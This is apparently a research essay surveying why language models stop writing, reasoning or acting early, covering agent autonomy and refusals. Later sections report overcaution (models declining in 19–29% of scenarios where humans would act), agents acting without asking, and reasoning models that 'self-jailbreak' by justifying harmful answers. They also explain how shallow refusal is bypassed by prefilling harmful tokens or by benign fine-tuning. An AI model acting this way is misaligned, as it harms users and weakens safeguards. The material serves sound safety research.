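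LongWriter's Llama model averaged 6,320 words on this task, but the length varied widely between runs. The model often repeated itself, and its quality score was only 66.7%. Training on long examples can evidently lengthen a model's output without making the writing good.

Forcing a model to write more does not always work, though. When Quan and colleagues set a minimum length and tried many random decoding settings, human ratings dropped sharply for texts longer than 2,000 words. The chapter titles may have kept He and colleagues' stories on track, although a version of their method without titles also did well on ordinary writing prompts.

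### Other explanations for short answers

Some models did have hard output limits. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Quan and colleagues tested could return at most 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so they could not have produced 10,000 words in one response whatever their training. But Bai and colleagues checked the outputs in their own study and found that none had been cut off by a token limit; the models had stopped on their own well before reaching it.

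Models do not seem to have a general preference for brevity. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Prompted in English, GPT-4o wrote 12% too many words when asked for 256 and 88% too few when asked for 8,192. Chatbots also do not reliably keep their replies short when they should. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) gave 76 models more than 300 prompts that called for a very short reply, and the amount of surplus text differed between models by an order of magnitude.

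The ceiling can also appear without preference training, since the GLM models trained on capped data had only been through SFT. Preference training can even weaken the ceiling. When Bai and colleagues ran a round of DPO with some preference pairs chosen partly for length, the length score on the longest requests rose from 80.3 to 90.3.

Refusals explain part of the shortfall at extreme lengths. Zhang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "exceeds the capacity" and found that, at 8,192 words, models on average declined or offered a fragment in more than 10% of cases. In English, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini overshot a 4,096-word target by 4% but fell 80% short of an 8,192-word target, producing about 1,600 words. Inability doesn't explain the shorter output, since the model can write 4,000 words on request. This looks more like trained avoidance than a lack of training examples, though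 confirming it would require OpenAI's training data.

Models do lose coherence over very long texts. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, disabled the end-of-text token in ten open models and made them write 16,000 tokens (around 12,000 words). At the default temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are picked, judged quality fell from about 5 out of 10 to about 2.5. When models could end their texts themselves, on prompts that asked for at least 2,000 words, 90% to 93% of texts stayed coherent and free of loops.

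Neither figure is strong evidence by itself, because a model forced to continue after its story has ended will write worse, and a model that stops early never reaches the length at which its writing might have become incoherent. Still, lack of ability is probably part of the explanation for small open models at 12,000 words. It is a poor explanation for stopping at 2,000, since the same kinds of model did well at several times that length after light training.

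Results from base models are the most serious challenge to the LongWriter account. Zhang and colleagues asked four of them for 8,192 words, with examples in the prompt so they would answer like assistants. Each model's average length fell between 567 and 1,090 words. Some refused, although they had never been through post-training. Chatbot text on the web is a plausible source of the refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem begins in pretraining, where the data may contain too few long texts.

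If the examples in the prompt were short, as they often are, they may have held the length down. But the result still rules out the simple explanation that base models readily write 8,000 words on request and SFT trains this out of them. GLM-4-9B, the model in the capped-data experiment, averaged 567 words here as a base model, so SFT on answers of up to 2,000 words may well have made it write more.

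Quan and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both findings. Pretraining includes plenty of long texts, but few that follow an instruction to write one. SFT could have supplied such examples but did not. On this view, the short article is still restraint by omission, because the model can write a longer one but has not been shown that a request calls for it. Its tendency to write at length on request was already weak before SFT, and SFT did not strengthen it.

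Results from prompting support this. Zhang and colleagues gave four assistants a structured outline and had them refine it before writing. GPT-4o mini missed the 8,192-word target by 85% without the outline and by 16% with it.

### Where current models stand

By 2025, the maximum length of answers already varied between models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 6,800 words when asked in English for 8,192, while GPT-4o wrote about 1,000. *LongWeave* (2025) found a similar shortfall in older models. When asked for 8,000 tokens, two versions of GPT-4o produced 739 and 948, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced about 2,400.

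Newer models write far more. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) collected essays that averaged 313,000 characters from GPT-5 and 28,000 from GPT-4o mini, although the models wrote them in parts. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, single plans written with no length limit averaged 7,084 words for GPT-6 Astra and 5,898 for GPT-5.4.

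When the same test set a limit of 3,000 words, all 30 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's plans exceeded it, as did 27 of 30 from Claude Opus 5. Frontier models no longer have a 2,000-word ceiling on tasks like this one, and some now have trouble staying within a limit. There may still be a higher ceiling. When Zhang and colleagues asked for 32,768 words in one response in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 71% short, and neither test of the newer models required that much at once.

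It disappeared, as one would expect if developers filled the gap in their data, and at least one did. Quan and colleagues report that Alibaba built their method into the Qwen2.5 models, which increased output from 1,000 words to 8,000. The cause is less certain for the proprietary models, because their size, pretraining and RL changed over the same period.

### Long reasoning from about a thousand examples

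Models can also show restraint in how much they reason. Until late 2024, most assistants wrote only a few lines of working before answering a math problem. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens first, trying approaches, checking results and going back when something fails. Two studies from early 2025 found that fine-tuning an ordinary assistant, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on a small set of demonstrations could turn it into a reasoning model.

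*LIMO*, by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), trained a model on 817 difficult math problems with long, carefully selected solutions. Its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. The researchers also trained the original model on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection whose solutions are mostly much shorter, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%. This drop would make sense if the NuminaMath examples mainly reinforced the habit of answering quickly.

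*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, a difference of one problem on the 30-problem test. The small test and differences in how the two teams ran it may also explain why the same starting model scored 26.7% in this paper and 16.5% in the other. The gains from training are too large for these factors to explain.

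The s1 team also intervened when the model stopped reasoning, much as He and colleagues later did with stories. When the model produced the end marker, the software replaced it with the word "Wait". This raised the score from 50% to 57% with no further training, so some of the remaining restraint was, again, just a tendency to stop too soon.

### Taught or elicited

Ye and colleagues argue that their examples drew out an ability the model already had from pretraining. (Their hypothesis extends LIMA's to reasoning, and a sequel, *LIMI*, extends it to agents.) The standard objection is that this makes the result much less surprising than "817 examples" suggests. Alibaba had added the training data of its specialized math models to Qwen2.5's pretraining, so the model had already been trained on a huge amount of worked mathematics before it was trained on the 817 solutions.

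The objection is correct, and Ye and colleagues' comparison supports it. They gave the same examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker pretraining, and it reached only about 10% on the AIME. So a small dataset does not teach mathematical reasoning to just any model. But for restraint by omission, what matters is that the ability was already there, not where it came from, and the objection does not dispute that it was there.

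Another way to test whether examples teach a model a skill or elicit one it already has is to corrupt their content. Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model on long solutions that ended in wrong answers, and its accuracy was only 3.2% lower than with correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps did much more harm. If the model had been learning mathematics from these solutions, wrong ones should have hurt it badly. It seems to have learned the form of long reasoning, in which each step builds on the one before, and supplied the mathematics itself.

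The 2026 results on RL from Morris and colleagues and from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also suggest that RL draws out abilities the model already has, at least for math. The search agents in *KARL* seem more to have learned new ones. Results from a few hundred demonstrations therefore don't settle what long RL training does.

In their writing experiments, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on another 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers before post-training. This raised the model's writing rating after RL from 1,221 to 1,447, but barely changed its rating after SFT, from 964 to 971. The comparison is imperfect because about 1% of the added text was reasoning from an earlier RL-trained model. Still, it suggests that SFT can leave much of a model's ability unused even when the demonstrations include the right behavior, since the model also copies the limits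 of whoever wrote them. A disappointing result after fine-tuning on a few examples is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do better.

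## Limited autonomy

Models can also stop too soon when they work as agents, with access to tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. The surrounding software runs each tool call the model writes, returns the result and lets the model continue. In most agents, this loop ends when the model writes a message with no tool call, which hands control back to the user. Ending a turn is therefore much like ending an article, and training can make a model do it too early in the same way.

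Ordinary chat demonstrations could well limit a model's autonomy. Each reply is a single message that ends the turn, so a model trained only on chat gets many examples of answering once and waiting, and none of making forty tool calls in a row.

### Four ways of stopping short

An agent with limited autonomy may stop after one step of a job that needs several. It may ask whether to continue, or describe an action, such as the edit that would fix a bug, without taking it. It may also give up on a problem it could still solve. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents that run into faults in their environment, calls this last behavior "premature handoff". The term covers agents that stop before they have enough evidence about a fault and agents that abandon a fault they could have repaired.

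Missing examples, deliberate training and lack of ability can each produce any of these behaviors, but they predict different details.

| Behavior | Omission | Deliberate training | Incapacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping after one step | A bare "continue" gets competent further work | Stops come at sensible points, such as after a plan that needs approval | Later steps fail even with prompting |
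| Asking whether to continue | Questions come regardless of the stakes | Questions cluster around costly, irreversible or ambiguous actions | Questions increase with difficulty, and answers help little |
| Proposing without acting | The model acts well once told to, or after a few examples | The model holds back mainly on actions that need permission | Tool calls fail or do the wrong thing |
| Giving up early | A nudge leads to a solution | The model stops at a real barrier and explains it | A nudge leads to more failed attempts |

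Passivity is different from deference. A passive agent hesitates because it has learned to end its turn, so it will probably be about as slow to rename a temporary file as to delete a database. Deference is restraint that developers intend, to keep the user in control of decisions that matter, so it should depend on what the action would do.

### LIMI's 78 demonstrations

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that a few examples can make a model more autonomous in *LIMI*, the sequel to LIMO. They assembled 78 requests, 60 from the real work of developers and researchers and 18 written by GPT-5 from pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. Four PhD students then worked on each request with GPT-5 as the agent, in a command-line program called SII CLI, until they succeeded. The records of these sessions, which include the model's reasoning, its tool calls,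 the results and the students' feedback, averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest was 152,000.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, and the smaller GLM-4.5-Air on these sessions. They tested both fine-tuned models on AgencyBench, which has ten tasks with several subtasks each, such as building a chat program in stages or identifying basketball players from clues. The score averages the share of requirements met in the first response, the share of requests completed within three rounds, and the rounds left unused.

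| Model | Added training | AgencyBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | None | 45.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | LIMI's 78 sessions | 73.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 260 sessions, mostly coding | 29.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7,610 web-agent examples | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.5 | 10,000 code-agent examples | 47.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 17.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | LIMI's 78 sessions | 34.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | None | 24.1% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that autonomy comes from careful selection of examples and not from their number. (They put LIMI's lead over the model trained on 10,000 examples at 53.7 percentage points. That is the relative gain, and the difference is 25.7 points.)

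### What the gain consists of

LIMI's dataset is larger than its count of 78 examples makes it seem. At 42,400 tokens per session, it contains 3.3 million tokens, about as much text as 250 articles of 10,000 words. The sessions also contain many more than 78 decisions to keep working. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a follow-up that used some of the same software, sessions averaged 116 tool calls in 85,000 tokens. At that rate, LIMI's sessions would contain about 4,500 tool calls, nearly all at points where a chat reply would have ended.

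A bigger problem for the omission account is that GLM-4.5's training already included many examples of agent behavior. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University's *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes "large-scale synthetic agent trajectories" in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The developers also trained a specialist agent model with RL and used its outputs as some of the millions of examples in the final model's SFT. GLM-4.5 solved 64.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, which it could not have done if it habitually stopped after one step.

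GLM-4.5's failures seem to have come mainly from mistakes rather than from stopping too early. Further rounds should have helped it a lot if it had been stopping early, but it met 37.8% of the requirements in its first response and completed only 47.4% of requests within three rounds. The comparison is rough because the two measures are slightly different. The paper's case studies also describe bugs and wrong answers. In the chat program, for instance, the message history did not display, and GLM-4.5 could not fix it.

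The test also favored LIMI. The research group that built LIMI also built AgencyBench and SII CLI, the program in which it collected the demonstrations and ran the test. The paper's sample request, for a version of the board game Gomoku, is also one of the ten benchmark tasks. The request may be only an illustration, but if it was in the training data, LIMI was trained on a tenth of the test.

Results on other benchmarks are much weaker. The paper reports an average of 57.2% for LIMI and 43.0% for GLM-4.5, but these averages include AgencyBench. GLM-4.5's figure is the mean of ten columns, three of them from AgencyBench, and the same formula would give LIMI 54.0%. On the seven columns from other benchmarks, LIMI averages 45.6% and GLM-4.5 42.1% with SII CLI. Without it, LIMI averages 49.7% and GLM-4.5 48.7%.

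So SII CLI lowered GLM-4.5's score on these tests by 6.5 points and LIMI's by 4.2, which suggests that the fine-tuning partly taught the model to work with unfamiliar software. In *AgencyBench*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar "home-field advantage" on a later, 138-task version of the benchmark, where models tended to do best in software made or optimized for them. This might also explain why the 260 other sessions hurt, since most of them probably showed competent, persistent work in a different program.

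GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote LIMI's demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from new skill. *daVinci-Agency* partly removes that possibility by having GLM-4.6 generate its own training sessions. The tasks were chains of related code changes, and the researchers kept only sessions that GLM-4.6 itself rated close to the real solution. Training on 239 of these sessions raised the model's average over six benchmark scores from 44.1% to 47.5%, though one of the six fell. On Toolathlon, a test of varied tool use, its score rose from 15.7% to 23.1%.

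This is better evidence that GLM-4.6 had some unused ability, although the grader saw the real solution and could give feedback for up to three rounds. But the trained model also used an average of 113,600 fewer tokens per task on SWE-bench. It did better by working more efficiently, whereas a model that had lost a habit of stopping early should have worked longer.

Smaller models gained little from the same data. The average score rose from 16.4% to 16.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 28.0% to 29.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. GLM-4.5-Air scored lower after LIMI's training than the full-sized GLM-4.5 had without it. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a lightweight model, found that agent performance kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of agent data, up to 340 billion tokens. Teaching a missing habit would take far less data, so much of small models' limited autonomy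 is probably due to a lack of ability.

### Restraint that developers intend

Developers also want agents to stop in some situations. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, and control side effects. But it does not ask agents to hesitate in general, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that they should fill in missing details on their own while taking care over effects in the real world.

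*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, including that they not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic uses the document in training. Documents like this can't prove that a given pause comes from training, but they make it less necessary to explain the pause by missing examples.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models hold back in the right situations. In each of 156 short scenarios, ten models chose whether to take a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios came in pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up a downloads folder, and the proposed action is to move a file to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

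The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when an action was irreversible, and 78 to 100 points less often when the user had not asked for it. Passivity would not produce such differences. The result for irreversible actions is less certain than it looks, because 13 of the 24 pairs that varied reversibility or the stakes also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. The scenarios also do not show where the deference came from. It could come from pretraining text, which contains many warnings about deleting files.

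The models were also sometimes too cautious, declining to act in 19% to 29% of the scenarios where most human annotators would have acted. Some of this could be passivity, but the annotators also often disagreed with each other.

### How much autonomy agents use

Deployed agents seem to use less autonomy than they could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each turn in sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from when Claude started working to when it stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

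Anthropic contrasts these times with an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The numbers are not directly comparable, because an agent may finish five hours of human work in a few minutes. But Anthropic found that, among its own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic calls the unused capacity a "deployment overhang".

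This overhang could easily pass for restraint by omission, but the timing points elsewhere. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and the same reasoning applies to training data, since a model's weights change only when a new version comes out. If new demonstrations had removed a habit of stopping, turn lengths should have jumped at releases. (Users don't all switch on the same day, which would blur a jump.)

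Users and product settings explain much of this limited autonomy. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and interrupting. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, interruptions before the agent could deliver anything useful were among the most common reasons for the lowest ratings.

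Claude also stopped by itself, and more than twice as often to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. The most common reasons for stopping were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
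| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent can't supply its own credentials, and requests for approval look like deference. Claude may have been passive in some of the stops in the two largest groups, if it asked users to run tests it could have run itself or to choose between options that hardly differed. The categories don't show whether this happened, and Claude assigned them, so they may make its stops sound more purposeful than they were.

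### Agents that stop too late

By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers have also added a lot of agent data to training. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a successor to the model LIMI started from, reports greatly expanding the agent and coding examples in supervised fine-tuning, with an emphasis on long tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports building over a million task instances and having an agent work on each to produce training data.

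Coding agents now tend to keep working after they have solved the problem. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later checked each version against tests the agent could not see. In successful runs, the median share of steps that came after the first correct version was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Most of this extra work was checking, which is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know it has succeeded. But across the settings they examined in detail, 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version ended with a broken one.

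These figures leave out runs that never produced a correct version, where agents might still give up too soon. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined failures directly in 800 attempts at scientific research tasks, averaging 92 steps per attempt. Stopping early and two other failures to change plan together made up only about 3% of the failures recorded.

In 82.5% of the attempts, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work but stopped there and submitted its conclusion unrevised. In one case, the fix needed only one line of code, so inability is a poor explanation. This habit could come from demonstrations in which self-review always leads straight to a finished report, but Fei and colleagues did not examine training data. They suggest that current models lack a working loop of checking and revising.

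Software can block premature stops without retraining the model. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), agents resumed unfinished tasks, and under an ordinary controller they stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs. This never happened when the software required evidence before accepting a stop. On three kinds of fault that were new to the test, the rule prevented six premature stops but produced only one more completed task (31 of 36, compared with 30). The numbers are small, but they suggest that agents often stopped because they were stuck.

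### The part that missing examples explain

Bai and colleagues removed the long examples from a model's training data to see whether its limit on article length moved. None of these studies runs an equivalent experiment for agents, which would train copies of one base model on sessions that end after 5, 20 or 80 tool calls. A simpler experiment would leave GLM-4.5 as it is and automatically reply "continue" whenever it stops. If that closed most of the gap to LIMI, it would show that GLM-4.5 mainly lacked persistence.

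The case that missing examples limit autonomy is currently strongest for capable models whose post-training was mostly chat, when they stop after one step or propose actions without taking them. Even there, the case rests more on how SFT works and on the results for length than on LIMI, whose starting model had already learned to act. Models seem to give up early mostly because they lack ability, and to ask before acting mostly because of training, product settings and users' choices. Missing examples therefore probably explain only a small part of the limited autonomy that remains in late 2026.

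Missing training examples may now explain more of the opposite fault, acting without asking the user. Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the tasks than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models were tested with explicit rules about when to act and followed them almost perfectly, so they were able to hold back.

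This could be a coverage gap. Developers usually keep only the agent demonstrations that succeed. The GLM-4.5 team checked that tool-using examples reached the expected end state, and Xiao and colleagues repeated each session until the task was complete. A session that rightly ends with an unanswered question could easily fail such a filter. An agent trained on the remaining sessions would see many examples of persistence and few of stopping to ask, even if its chat training had taught it when to ask.

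## Refusals

Agents may ask too rarely because their demonstrations seldom show them asking. Refusing, by contrast, is mostly trained avoidance, because developers pair harmful requests in the training data with replies that decline them. These examples still leave gaps, and models also refuse some requests that no developer wanted them to refuse.

### Refusing before post-training

Post-training strengthens a tendency to refuse that base models already have. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and to the chat models built on them, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already selective.

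One obvious suspect is ChatGPT, whose refusals have spread across the web and into later pretraining data. The researchers therefore included LLaMA 1, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It refused about half of the harmful requests anyway. Chatbot text is evidently not necessary for a base model to refuse. People turn each other down in writing all the time, and the prompts labeled the speaker "Assistant", a role in which declining to help with a crime is a plausible next line. (One commenter guessed that a base model would expect fewer scruples from a "henchman".)

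Refusal rates depend heavily on the prompt. A follow-up check in the comments found that Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused only 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though often by claiming not to understand or not to be capable. The 48% is best read as proof that base models refuse a lot, not as a stable property of any of them.

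LLaMA 1 was an exception in how it refused. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had traced refusal in chat models to one direction in the network's internal activations, roughly the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. In the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, refusal depended on the same direction as in their chat versions, so post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing the direction from LLaMA 1's base model did not stop its refusals, which were also short and blunt, while its chat version moralized at length.

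Kissane and colleagues suggest that leaked ChatGPT text may explain why refusals by newer base models so closely resemble those of chat models. That is plausible, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and commenters pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Qwen 1.5's pretraining data may have included synthetic text and instruction examples, as its successor's did. Three models are too few to separate these causes.

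A more recent model family shows how much post-training adds. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should usually decline. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of cases. After SFT, the standard assistant did so in 3.0%. Preference training then raised the rate and RL lowered it again, to 3.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from demonstrations, which agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that SFT sets most of Gemini's safety properties. (The base model's figure flatters it a little, because a useless reply counts as safe.)

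### The first few words

Refusals tend to start the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a base model can appear safe if its replies start this way. When the researchers supplied "I cannot" as the first words, harmful replies from Llama 2's base model fell from 68.6% to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", they fell to 2.1%. A model learns in pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one.

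Post-training can therefore get most of the desired result by changing only the first few tokens. To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions and compared the chat model with its base model at every token of that answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(k) = Σᵥ π_chat(v) log [π_chat(v) / π_base(v)]

where v runs over all possible k-th tokens, and both models see the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) is zero where the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

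The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability to zero, the product is zero, even if the second is still 1. Testers who only send requests and read the replies will therefore miss the problem.

The cause is missing training examples, since nobody writes a demonstration that gives half of a harmful answer and then refuses. RL does not fill this gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning and so never receives a penalty for continuing one.

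To fill the gap, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 recovery examples, each made up of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came at the start of the reply. Otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, even if the switch was abrupt, and the loss covered only the refusal. The team also mixed in ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve the rest of its behavior.

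| Condition | Harmful replies before | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Requests with text optimized to prevent refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The divergence from the base model now extended much further into the harmful answers. Scores on general tests barely moved. The first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the model had practiced recovering at exactly these depths, and they leave open what happens 500 tokens into a reply. The other two rows are better evidence, since the examples did not demonstrate those situations. (PEARL, a later method, extends the recovery idea.)

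Models also fail to recognize some harmful requests. LIMA, whose training data included 13 refusals, tended to fail when the malicious intent was implicit, and models with much more safety training still sometimes do. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely every time when the harmful request appeared outright in a long text, but were less reliable when they had to piece it together from scattered fragments. Safety demonstrations mostly state the request in a sentence or two, so this looks like another situation they rarely cover, although combining fragments is also harder in itself.

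### Erosion under harmless training

If refusal depends on the first few tokens of a reply, further training on any topic should weaken it if that training changes how replies begin. Several 2026 studies measured this effect and found that it can be very large.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In 84 of the versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on as few as 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026). The two teams used different harmful requests, so the rates in the table can be compared only within each study.

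| Study | Model | Harmless training | Harmful compliance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 instruction examples, LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,600 instruction examples, all weights | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 1,600 instruction examples, LoRA | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
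| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 Alpaca examples, LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% |

The 100-example results need some caution because the same training lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged more than refusal. With LoRA, 100 examples left both knowledge and refusal nearly intact. But LoRA only delayed the loss of refusal, which was severe by 5,000 examples even though MMLU had dropped just 3 points.

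The kind of data matters too. Cao and colleagues did 21 LoRA runs with Alpaca on their seven main models, and refusal weakened in all of them, by a median of 22 points. A set of coding instructions weakened it in 15 of 21 runs. Math word problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though the math problems raised harmful compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same collection of math problems substantially weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, where Cao and colleagues found no loss, so the effect does not depend only on the subject of the data. Math solutions may usually be safer because their openings would make no sense as a reply to a harmful request, whereas Alpaca's answers open in ways that could begin a reply to any request.

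The absence of refusals from Alpaca-style data can't explain much of the loss of refusals after fine-tuning, because a chat model already gives refusal almost no probability on harmless requests, and training on them can barely lower it. More likely, the model learns to open with a direct answer on harmless requests and then does the same on harmful ones.

Measurements inside the models fit this. Guo and colleagues tracked the scores of refusing and complying words through the layers of a fine-tuned Llama. The score for refusing words still rose toward the output, but the score for complying words rose earlier and higher. Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful requests from a chat model's activations, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of the model. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well on every version as they had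 on the original. At the last token before the answer, the median separation between harmful and harmless requests was 38% of its original size in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 87% where it had not.

So the model still has the information that a request is harmful, but acts on it less. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources, where the separation at the end of the request did shrink somewhat, to 84%.

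More refusal examples do not help much. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on either 256 or 10,000 extra refusal examples, and both versions then refused every request in the test. After further training on 100 Alpaca examples, the 256-example version complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests and the 10,000-example version with 59.6%. One would expect this, because SFT updates shrink once the model confidently refuses the requests in its data.

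Protecting the opening tokens helps more. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they penalized large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. This result is the best evidence that shallow alignment contributes to the loss of refusals.

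The damage is easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought Guo and colleagues' models back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. That rate does not show whether the repaired models also began to refuse harmless requests, and multiple-choice tests of knowledge would not show it either. It also takes very few harmful examples to remove most of a model's refusals.

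### Reasoning training

In the experiments above, training on math problems with short solutions mostly did not change refusal, but Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that training on long reasoning weakened it. They compared open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from. The starting models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful prompts, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. One family of reasoning models, s1.1 (a later version of s1), was trained on only 1,000 examples.

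When asked directly, the three reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested still classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe. In many cases, though, they justified answering anyway. Given a request for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, suggested that the user might be a security professional, and outlined a plan. Such justifications accompanied 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. Phrases such as "maybe the user" did not occur in s1.1's training data, so the model did not copy these justifications from its demonstrations.

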